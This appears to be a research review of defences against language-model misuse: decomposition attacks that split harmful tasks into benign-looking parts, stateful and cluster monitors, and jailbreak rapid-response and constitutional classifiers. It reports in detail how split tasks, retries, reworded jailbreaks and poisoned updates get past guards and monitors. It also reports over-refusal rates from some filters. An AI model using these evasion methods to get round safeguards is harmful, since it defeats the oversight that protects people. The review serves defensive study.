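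Three guard models that weren't used to build the benchmark classified each part in isolation. Llama Guard 4 labeled 97.3% of the parts benign, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 parts by hand and agreed with the guards' labels in 95% to 99% of cases, so the guards weren't failing to detect obvious harm.

A guard has several chances to flag each task. If it flags 3% of parts, independently of one another, it will flag at least one part in $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17%, of six-part tasks. The true share would be lower if the flagged parts belong mostly to a few tasks. The test leaves out harmless requests from other users, so it doesn't measure how often the guards would flag them.

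Seven agents then attempted each task, once whole and once in parts, with their conversation history cleared between parts. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 43% to 68% of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the whole tasks. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake with its tools. More capable agents might therefore complete more split tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

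DecompBench makes defense easier in one respect, because all the parts of a task act on the same files and databases. Whoever runs that environment therefore has a record that connects the parts. A service that answers questions in separate chats has no such record.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied questions rather than actions. They needed questions that were both hard and reliably refused, because an attacker has no reason to split a task that a weak model without safeguards can do alone. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates and applied three filters. Strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, safety-trained Claude models had to refuse, and weak open models had to get the answer wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions passed all three, along with some on cybersecurity.

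When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, it got 45.3% right, and 50.6% after the researchers trained it to split questions better. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would account for some of the correct answers. The best jailbreak reached 18.7% on GPT-5. On models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks did better than splitting, so splitting seems to help attackers most against the models that refuse most reliably.

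The researchers also tested whether a guard could distinguish parts of these refused questions from parts of questions that chat models readily answer. They report the AUC (called AUROC in the multilingual tests), where 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the prompts, it scored 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts.

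Fine-tuning the guard is equivalent here to adding examples to a store. The conditions favoured the guard because the same model had split both the training and the test questions, yet the guard still ranked the parts in the wrong order in about one pair out of four. The comparison was hard because the harmless questions came from the same sensitive subjects. Separating these parts from everyday traffic would be easier, but most of the people the guard blocked by mistake would have a professional reason to ask.

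### Reading one user's history, or one conversation

If no single request reveals the harmful task, the filter has to consider several together. The simplest version stores a user's latest requests and runs a classifier on them as a group. Brown and colleagues found that this works when a large share of the requests is harmful, but fails when harmless requests displace the harmful ones from the record.

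They therefore kept the 30 requests with the highest harm scores from the user's whole history, however old. This buffer raised the fine-tuned Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised Llama 3 70B's from 0.71 to 0.86, apparently because the larger model was better at identifying what the requests had in common.

False alarms still rose sharply for every classifier when most of an attacker's requests were harmless. Long histories can cause a similar problem for harmless users. If 3% of a harmless user's requests look slightly suspicious, the buffer contains only those requests after 1,000 requests. The experiment used histories of 10 to 400 requests, so it doesn't show how well the buffer would work for someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year.

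*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 configurations of monitors that read an agent's conversation as it unfolds. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, covering split tasks and prompt injections. For the split tasks, it uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm. A language model wrote the agent's replies and the tools' output.

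They scored timing as well as detection. A transcript's harm window starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. For split tasks, the median window is ten messages long. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The next table gives results for split tasks, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

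| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without context | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first model quotes from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

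Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only about half the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered the window scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early. Many were on preparatory steps, and an early flag still stops the attack, so the timing window is a strict standard for a filter that only needs to block attacks. But a monitor that flags a conversation before the agent has done anything harmful may also stop users whose task would have stayed harmless. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

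These AUCs are much higher than those for the buffer. One probable reason is that the monitors received every part in order, along with the agent's actions. An attacker can hide this context by opening a new chat for each part, and can also hide the user's history by opening a new account for each part.

### Searching everyone's requests for the other parts

A service can connect parts of a task across chats and accounts by searching a bank of past requests from all its users. In the design Liao and colleagues tested, an encoder finds the requests in the bank nearest to a new one. A guard then reads the new request with these neighbours, infers the task they would jointly serve and gives a verdict. This design resembles an exemplar guard, except that the neighbours are unlabelled and most would be ordinary requests rather than known attacks.

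Ordinary encoders group texts by wording and subject, so they are unlikely to place a battery question near a calibration question. The researchers therefore used contrastive learning to fine-tune MiniLM, a small encoder with 22 million parameters. They treated two parts of the same task as a match and parts of other tasks as non-matches. This trains the encoder to place questions close together when they could serve one purpose, even if they share no subject.

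They tested it on a new set of tasks by searching with each part of a task and measuring recall at 10, the share of the task's other parts among the ten nearest requests. They repeated the test after a language model had reworded the requests.

| Encoder | Recall at 10, original | Recall at 10, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM before fine-tuning | 0.691 | 0.530 |
| Harrier | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.719 | 0.588 |
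| MiniLM after fine-tuning | 0.766 | 0.649 |

The fine-tuned encoder did best, although Harrier and the Qwen encoder are more than 25 times its size. The base encoder did better than the robot example suggests, so the parts of these tasks probably shared many words. Rewording lowered the base encoder's score by 16 points and the fine-tuned encoder's by 12, which suggests that fine-tuning reduced the reliance on shared words without removing it.

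The next table shows how many harmful requests four guards caught when they read reworded requests alongside neighbours from the fine-tuned encoder. For comparison, the last column replaces the neighbours with five random parts of the same task.

| Guard | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 5 parts of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
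| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

Every guard did better with more neighbours. Better retrieval could add little more here, because the guards still missed between 22% and 38% of the harmful requests when given five genuine parts of the task. A larger guard did not help either. Qwen3-14B was the most precise of the four guards but caught the fewest harmful requests.

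With five neighbours, precision ranged from 86% to 95%. If about half of the test requests were harmful, Qwen3-8B, which had 91% precision, wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the harmless ones. Liao and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to choose cases for review, and leave each service to set its own rules for blocking.

Results with an encoder from Jina complicate the explanation for these gains. Its recall at 10 for reworded requests was only 0.057. Yet when Qwen3-8B was given five examples retrieved by this encoder, it caught 67.5% of the harmful requests, almost the same as with the base MiniLM (68.0%). The recall figure may be a mistake, since the Jina encoder did nearly as well as the others in a later test. If the figure is correct, the guard must be recognising harm from parts of other harmful tasks. Such parts were plentiful in this bank because it held only split tasks,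 but they would be rare in real traffic.

The later test used banks of 50,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 2,005 parts of split tasks, the researchers checked whether the nearest request came from the same task. With the fine-tuned encoder, it did in about 95% of cases. The figure fell to 77% when they added, for each part, five similar requests from other tasks. These similar requests, at most about 10,000 in total, reduced accuracy much more than the 50,000 unrelated ones did, and a busy service would accumulate similar requests every day.

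The average also combines very different results for harmful tasks, which the search was meant to catch, and harmless ones. In the hardest condition, which added more competing tasks, the encoders found a matching part first for only 51% to 62% of the harmful parts, compared with 88% to 96% of the harmless parts.

### Deciding from the history without a guard

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, do without the guard model and decide from similarity alone. If $g$ is an encoder trained to recognise shared purpose and $H$ contains all earlier requests, TwinGate blocks a new request $x$ when

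$$\max_{q \in H} \cos\big(g(x), g(q)\big) > t.$$

This method applies the similarity filter's rule to the service's whole history instead of the example store. Nobody has to label the history, because the training is meant to bring two requests close together only if they serve the same harmful task. Training moves the parts of one harmful task toward each other and away from harmless requests, but it never moves any request toward a harmless one. If it also grouped harmless requests tightly, the filter would mistake any two users with the same hobby for an attack.

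Many people ask popular questions in nearly the same words, so these questions still need protection from the rule. A second, ordinary encoder first checks whether a request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict and skips the rule.

On tasks that weren't in the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When it caught a task, it did so by the third part on average, so the attacker typically already had one or two answers. It can't normally catch the first part, because there is nothing yet for it to match. The same three models split the tasks for both training and testing, so tasks split in a different way could be harder to recognise.

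Clustering avoids comparing each request with the whole history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each conversation for suspicion. It then embeds the conversation and assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. The monitor keeps each cluster's most suspicious entries, regardless of which accounts they came from. When the sum of a cluster's highest scores exceeds a set limit, a language model reviews those entries together to determine whether they form one attack. A single very suspicious request also triggers this review.

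Several mildly suspicious requests can together prompt a review that none would have prompted alone. Few requests reach the language model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

The researchers split cyberattack tasks across accounts and hid them in harmless traffic from coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's requests. The next table compares the cluster-based monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time.

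| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cluster-based | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cluster-based | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both levels of background traffic and caught attacks earlier. But both monitors did worse with more background traffic, and on a real service harmless conversations may outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to 1.

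Six people who could inspect the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months. They found that parts of one task could end up in neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters at once. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that clustering similar queries largely stopped standard attacks that refine a jailbreak over many attempts, but not attackers who adapted to the clustering.

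### When the service can't tell who is combining the answers

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what the best possible monitor could do against an attacker who uses identities that the service can't connect. (Bowen Sun is the first author of both this study and TwinGate.) Their monitor has unlimited computing power and a full record of past requests, including which ones are linked to the same account. It can also have exact information about what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. The only information it lacks is which answers end up with the same person.

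Three new accounts that ask about batteries, motors and calibration, one topic each, could belong to a single robot builder or to three strangers. If the service receives the same requests in the same order in both cases, any rule it follows will make the same decisions, even though a project succeeds only in the first case. Reading the model's answers or internal activations doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

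The monitor can still stop attacks if it accepts false blocks, and the study works out the price. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes the requests in advance and doesn't retry after a block.
- The task requires every part, and there is no other way to complete it.
- For each part, harmless users ask for the same thing, and nothing the service observes makes the attacker's request any likelier than theirs to be the harmful one.
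- No request counts towards more than one harmful task.

Let $c_i$ be the number of harmless requests for part $i$. To stop the task with probability $r$, the monitor has to block some part with probability $r$. Since it can't single out the attacker's request, it must on average block at least $r \cdot \min_i c_i$ harmless ones too. If it can afford to block $B$ harmless requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can reach is

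$$\max\Big\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{\min_i c_i}\Big\}.$$

For the robot project, the smallest $c_i$ is 60. The monitor could stop every project by blocking all 60 harmless calibration questions, or stop half of the projects by blocking 30 on average. More memory or accuracy cannot improve this tradeoff, so stronger protection always means more false blocks.

The third assumption matters most, and it fails when harmless users are easy to recognise. Suppose nearly everyone who asks about calibration uses an account that has asked about it before. The monitor can then block the first question from any unfamiliar account and confirm the familiar ones. In Sun and colleagues' data, the ideal monitor could stop every attack this way by blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same parts. When harmless requests came from accounts as new as the attacker's, it had to block 17.5% of them.

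Retries remove most of that advantage. In the favourable case, the calculated attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt per part to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The attacker learns from each decision what gets through, while the monitor receives no feedback on whether a block was correct. For example, if each attempt at a part has a 30% chance of getting through, an attacker allowed five attempts at each of three parts obtains all three with probability $(1 - 0.7^5)^3$, or about 58%.

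The researchers also tested existing kinds of defence on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within these limits, the best practical defence let 97.6% of the tasks through. When the tasks came from families the defences hadn't encountered, at least 99% got through after one attempt and all got through after two. The adapted versions of TwinGate and the cluster-based monitor blocked none of the attacks on either set of tasks.

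Most of the defences could distinguish requests for these pieces of code from unrelated traffic almost perfectly, so poor understanding of the requests wasn't the main problem. A monitor with an exact record of which request supplied which piece stopped all attacks only by also blocking about 22% of the harmless requests for the same code. A hypothetical monitor that also had a record of who would combine the answers stopped all attacks without blocking any harmless requests.

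These results look much worse than the earlier ones for TwinGate and clustering, largely because the harmless requests were different. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web traffic, most of which has little in common with the parts of an attack. Sun and colleagues deliberately collected harmless requests for the same things as those parts. Their version of TwinGate also cut long requests short, which may have weakened it. Which test is closer to real use depends on how many honest users ask for the parts that attackers need, which can't be determined from public data.

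The researchers made sure that each piece of code had between 10 and 53 harmless requests, so no task depended on anything unusual. The 17.5% is therefore not an estimate for a real service. Harmless requests are spread far less evenly in the robot example, where blocking all 60 calibration questions affects only 1% of the 5,860 harmless requests for the three parts. If a harmful task needs one thing that few honest people ask for, an operator can guard that part with tolerable disruption to honest users. For tasks made entirely of common questions, the operator needs information from outside the requests.

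Sun and colleagues list several possible measures. A service can link identities more reliably through payment or reputation, or use rate limits to make new ones harder to create. It can also ask for privacy-preserving credentials, which can show that a user has passed a check without revealing who they are. A service that runs agents can restrict their tools, or isolate them so that one agent's output can't easily be used in another's task. All of these measures also put some burden on honest users.

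### What a history of requests costs its users

Unlike an ordinary example store, a bank for finding split tasks is useful only if the service keeps and searches everyone's questions, including those about illness, debt or divorce. Liao and colleagues did not address privacy, consent, retention, access or auditing in their experiments, but they say a working system would have to. Pramod and colleagues explicitly describe a monitor as a means of surveillance.

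Storage is a minor obstacle. A service with a million requests a day would need about 23 gigabytes to store a month of embeddings, at 384 numbers per request and two bytes per number. TwinGate's decision rule needs only embeddings and past verdicts, so it could work without the original text, whereas a guard that reads the neighbouring requests needs their full text. Storing only embeddings lowers the risk if someone steals the bank, but an embedding still reflects what its request was about.

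A service can keep less, but each way of doing so gives up some protection. If it deletes requests after 30 days, it can't connect parts of a task that arrive more than 30 days apart. If it keeps only each user's most suspicious requests, as the 2025 buffer does, it stores far less text, but the file on each person would do particular harm if it leaked or if an investigator read it without the thousands of ordinary requests that surrounded those it kept.

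False blocks also become harder to correct than in a similarity filter, where an analyst can remove the stored example that caused the block. When a monitor combines requests from several accounts, it may block someone because of strangers' requests, and the service can't fully explain the decision without disclosing those requests. Liao and colleagues warn that their own method could block someone in this way when it retrieves unrelated requests that happen to look harmful together.

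Stronger identity checks would reduce this kind of error by letting a service search one person's history instead of everybody's. They would also end anonymous use, which would hurt most the people with good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously, such as patients or whistleblowers. An operator could limit the checks and the stored history to the few subjects where a completed task could kill many people, but split tasks on other subjects would then often get through.

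## Adding generated variants, strategies and rules to the store

No stored example can catch a harmful task whose parts all look ordinary. Storing more examples can help against other attacks, but the operator may have only one or two examples of a new attack. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more protection from each example, or to start from something more general.

A jailbreak combines an aim, such as getting instructions for fraud, with a method of getting the request past the defences, such as encoding it. A newly observed attack is an example of one such combination. A language model can generate more examples by writing attacks that use the same method for other aims. An operator can also store a description of the method, which represents its use for any aim, or write rules about aims and generate examples for each one.

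### Generating variants of an observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, introduced variant generation, which they call proliferation. Attackers had broken several new defences within hours of their release, so the researchers argued that developers should also get better at noticing new attacks and blocking them quickly. Anthropic now uses this approach in its production safeguards, according to Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*. It has four steps:

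1. The operator notices an attack that obtained a harmful answer.
2. A language model reads the attack and summarises its strategy.
3. The same model uses that strategy to write a new attack with a different harmful aim. It makes up to 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over many aims.
4. The operator updates the defence with the observed attacks, the variants and a set of harmless requests.

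To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six attack strategies, including encoded requests, conversations that escalate gradually and requests that another model rewrites until they work. The defence learns from attacks that pursue one set of 100 harmful aims and is then tested on attacks that pursue a different 100, so it can't succeed by memorising topics. A further test set uses new aims and alters each strategy.

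The generator doesn't always produce a real attack. In one published failure, it was supposed to write a request for a weapon but asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household materials. If the operator labels such a text harmful, the defence learns to block harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on similar generated data and found that poor examples may make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that an unguarded model gives a harmful answer to each generated attack.

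### Five defences from the same examples

Peng and colleagues gave the same attacks and variants to five defences, all of which act before the chat model answers.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks and variants |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a text pattern for each attack and revises it up to four times if it misses the attack or matches a known harmless request. Any match blocks a request. |
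| Classifier on embeddings | Logistic regression learns to separate the attacks from harmless requests. |
| Few-shot guard | Llama Guard 2 reads the five most similar attacks before it judges a request. |
| Fine-tuned guard | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests. |
| Defensive prompt | A language model writes safety reminders, and the system adds one to each request, chosen by similarity to past attacks. |

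The fine-tuned guard did best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions, averaged over three chat models. These reductions are relative, so if 25% of attacks had succeeded before the update, 0.1% of attacks using the same strategies and 1.6% of those using the altered versions would succeed after it.

Regular expressions also cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies after one example, but they did much worse on the altered versions, as did the embedding-based classifier. Both depend heavily on wording, which the alterations changed. The few-shot guard, a simple exemplar guard, lost less of its protection, and the defensive prompt sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones.

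All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, though the researchers consider the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard added the fewest refusals, partly because the researchers reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. Its harmless training requests also came from the same collection as the harmless test requests, so it might do worse on another service's traffic.

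None of the five is strictly a similarity filter. Such a filter would also block any harmless requests close to each added variant, whereas a fine-tuned guard can learn from the harmless examples to allow such requests.

### What the extra variants contribute

To isolate the effect of the variants, Peng and colleagues changed how many they used while still observing only one attack per strategy. Without any variants, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks on average, counting familiar and altered attacks together. With the maximum of 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the observed attacks until both training sets were the same size, so the amount of training text doesn't explain the difference.

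A thousand variants of an attack with different aims help a guard separate the method from the aim, because only the method stays the same. Repeating one attack many times doesn't help with this, since the aim stays the same too. Variants helped the other defences less. They roughly halved attack success rates against regular expressions and the classifier on embeddings, and barely improved the defensive prompt.

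The quality of the generator mattered less than the number of variants. Moving from a generator with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion lowered the fine-tuned guard's attack success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily in between. The other defences improved little.

The 93.6% figure comes from a benchmark that never withheld a whole strategy, so each altered attack had a close relative among the examples. The altered encoding attack, for instance, replaced one simple code with another, and the altered version of an attack that uses many examples used more of them. In the grid, the experiment shows that one cell can be enough to cover most of its row and some neighbouring rows, but it gives no estimate for a method unlike any of the six. The attackers also didn't adapt to the updated defence, and Peng and colleagues say that people who know how it works may find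 ways around it.

### The delay before the update

Someone has to notice an attack before anyone can generate variants of it. The benchmark assumes that a slower check, such as human review, can identify harmful answers after users have received them. In practice, an operator might learn of an attack through monitoring, a researcher's report or a bounty programme that pays for such reports.

If an attack succeeds $n$ times a day, and the operator takes $d$ days to notice it and $u$ days to update the filter, users receive about $n(d+u)$ harmful answers before the update. With 40 successes a day, six days to notice and one day to update, that is 280 answers. Cutting the update time from a day to an hour reduces the total only to about 242. Cutting the time to notice to one day instead would reduce it to 80. Variant generation shortens only the update, so it may prevent only a small share of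 the harmful answers if the operator is slow to notice the attack.

Some delay is tolerable when each success does little harm, or when an attacker needs to keep using the method for weeks. It is also more tolerable if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous. But a service needs a defence that works on the first attempt if a single answer could directly cause serious harm, for example by supplying the missing detail for a mass-casualty weapon.

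Many dangerous projects fall in between, because they require a long series of correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a person using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. A guarded model gives a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, which lowers the average chance per step to 77%. The chance of completing the whole process falls from $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%. The true reduction would be smaller, because real steps are not independent and people can recover from mistakes, but partial protection clearly helps more when the attacker needs many answers.

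A defence that updates itself takes part of its training data from attackers. Huang and colleagues found that attackers can use this to poison the defence, so that it blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. Operators therefore need to screen incoming attacks before the generator reads them and use a generator that resists instructions hidden in the text it processes. Testing each update on harmless requests from many subjects before release would also reveal some of the damage.

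### Storing descriptions of attack strategies

A store can also hold descriptions of attack strategies. *GuardrailAgent* keeps about 2,400 jailbreak prompts alongside summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. If a request matches no stored prompt, a language model checks it against the summaries. This step is meant to catch known methods in unfamiliar wording, but it slows the input check to 6.8 seconds per request.

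The developers ran each step separately on nine kinds of attack. The strategy summaries alone detected most kinds well. The stored prompts did better on PAIR and TAP, two automated attacks in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. These rewrites vary so much that a short summary of the method doesn't capture what they have in common.

Another experiment tested how well the strategy summaries make up for missed matches. The developers took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and replaced words in each with synonyms until it no longer matched any stored prompt, for up to 20 rounds. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%). The strategy check then caught 184 of them, so 48 (3.3% of the total) passed the whole input check, and 20 led to a harmful answer.

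This was a weak attack, however, because the original prompts had passed the input check more often, 6.9% of the time. The rewriting was also meant only to avoid matching the stored prompts, whereas an attacker who knew about the summaries would try to disguise the strategy as well.

The store already included most of the attack methods in the main test. It had summaries of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, and its stored prompts included outputs from GCG and PAIR. But the system detected only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks and 78% to 91% of TAP attacks, depending on the chat model, compared with 100% of attacks that reuse a fixed template. Whether a method is in the store is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter covers it, and how much the method's outputs vary matters at least as much.

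The closest thing to a test on prompts from outside the store used more than 2,000 jailbreaks written by people. *GuardrailAgent* detected 87.5% of them, and Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0%. Some of these jailbreaks may still share templates with the stored prompts, which also came partly from online communities.

If the input check misses an attack but a separate check on the answer catches it, the system also adds that prompt to the store. When it started with no stored knowledge, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks, although it improved much less on PAIR and TAP.

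But the loop can learn only from attacks that the answer check catches. In a test on prompts that had drawn harmful answers from an unguarded model, 13.7% got past the input check, and the answer check caught 15.9% of those. More than four in five of the prompts that got past the input check, which are the most useful examples, would therefore never reach the store.

Automatic collection also adds harmless prompts to the store. The system finds its prompts by searching for popular datasets with "jailbreak" in the title. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, and in the two published examples of these errors, the stored "jailbreak" was harmless. One was a request for a travel itinerary, and the other asked the model to act as a coding mentor.

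### Rules written after an attack succeeds

The system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores rules instead of requests. Its memory starts empty. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a rule with a label for the method, a description of it and an instruction to refuse. One rule might be that if a request uses nested role-play to obtain dangerous instructions, the model should refuse and give no steps. The rule leaves out the topic, so it can apply to every aim in its row of the grid.

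For each new request, a language model picks the label that fits, if any, and the system retrieves at most two rules. Another model call determines whether the system refuses firmly, refuses gently or answers. A judge then rates the response's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and if the score is 7 or more, the system creates a new rule.

Hu and Hooi tested four kinds of attack, each in a separate stream with batches of 20. On Gemini 3 Flash, attack success fell to almost zero after the first batch. The next table gives overall attack success rates with Qwen2.5-7B as the chat model, including the early successes that the system needs to learn from. The last column is for AegisLLM, a defence that also makes several model calls but stores nothing between requests.

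| Attack | No defence | Rule memory | AegisLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested role-play (DeepInception) | 14.6% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Requests disguised as code (CodeChameleon) | 57.0% | 1.4% | 4% |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 27.0% | 1.1% | 2% |
| Altered character order (FlipAttack) | 30.4% | 0.4% | 1% |

The rule memory works well on these attacks, but a system without memory comes within three percentage points of it on every attack and beats it on one. Careful inspection of each request may therefore provide much of the protection.

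The researchers also removed parts of their system one at a time. Attacks succeeded substantially more often when the system could no longer write new rules, when it applied all rules to every request, and when it used rules only as reminders. This shows that their design needs its memory. They didn't compare rules with stored requests, though, and stored requests might have done just as well on these attacks. Two published role-play attacks are nearly identical except for the aim, so a similarity filter that had stored the first might have blocked the second. Hu and Hooi say their system also withstands an attack that combines several methods, but they give no figures.

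The rules increased false alarms. On harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% once the system had learned from all four attacks, but the researchers claim in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the false alarms to the labelling step, which misclassified phrases such as "kill a process", a routine computing term, as attacks. That explanation seems right, but such errors lead to extra refusals only once there is a rule to apply.

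The experiment by Choi and colleagues described earlier is the best direct comparison of stored requests with stored descriptions. Structured descriptions stopped many more attacks than raw cases but caused many more false refusals. The complete system, which also checks whether each retrieved case applies, had the best balance of precision and recall on all six jailbreak methods tested and the lowest attack success on five. General descriptions therefore seem to need a further check to avoid blocking harmless users.

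### When a rule is too broad

Rules cause false alarms most easily where similar requests deserve different verdicts. A rule against nested role-play may block both an attack and a request from a novelist whose characters tell each other stories. *LiSA* (2026) keeps a broad rule but adds narrower exceptions wherever similar past cases had different correct verdicts.

It also reuses a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it. A rule that was right in three cases out of three has the same observed accuracy as one that was right in 30 out of 30, but it deserves less trust. *LiSA* therefore relies on a cautious lower estimate of a rule's accuracy. If a rule has been right $s$ times and wrong $f$ times, and every accuracy was equally plausible at the start, its true accuracy $p$ has the distribution

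$$p \sim \text{Beta}(s+1,\, f+1).$$

Suppose the operator uses the value that $p$ exceeds with 95% probability. After $s$ correct verdicts and no errors, this value is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.47 for three verdicts and 0.91 for 30. If the operator requires at least 0.8, the first rule needs more evidence before it can be added. The same requirement also delays good rules against new attacks, and rapid updates were supposed to shorten that delay.

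### Policies that generate their own examples

Developers can begin with a written policy instead of waiting for attacks. Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, wrote a "constitution" that lists the kinds of content a filter should block and the kinds it should allow. In their chemical-weapons version, the blocked content covers acquiring, producing and weaponising restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes school chemistry, common medicines and cooking.

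A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Other steps translate and reword these texts or apply known jailbreak methods to them, and a model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The resulting texts are the training data for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the chat model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

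The grid's columns come from the constitution, and its rows are the known jailbreak methods. The researchers found that the classifiers improved with more training data and, in general, with more ways of altering the text. Class-RAG's scores also rose as its library grew, but the developers of these classifiers can produce more examples without waiting for anyone to attack. They turned to classifiers partly because training the chat model itself on successful attacks had not generalised reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

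In tests on jailbreaks that used methods and alterations missing from the training data, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded with the classifiers in place, compared with 86% when the chat model relied on its own safety training. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also outperformed a language model prompted with 32 examples from the training data.

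The result is good evidence that the filter can recognise familiar aims in unfamiliar forms. The attempts did not test unfamiliar aims, because they all concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution. The result is also less clear for the classifier that reads answers, because the researchers withheld ways of altering requests, and the answers may still have resembled the training data. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the chat model's answers worse, which may have made them look more suspicious.

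About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no operator could have used it. Rephrasing a harmful question until it sounded harmless was one of the two main ways participants scored points. The researchers think many of the resulting answers were less useful than the scores suggested.

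### Attacks that the first classifiers missed

Further testing found two weaknesses. In one kind of attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two of these attacks reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

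Their main remedy was a single classifier that takes both the request and the answer as input. They trained it with their standard method for request classifiers, using no special examples for the new task. The improvement therefore came mostly from including the answer in the input, not from adding rules.

Paid testers attacked this version and two later ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

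| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
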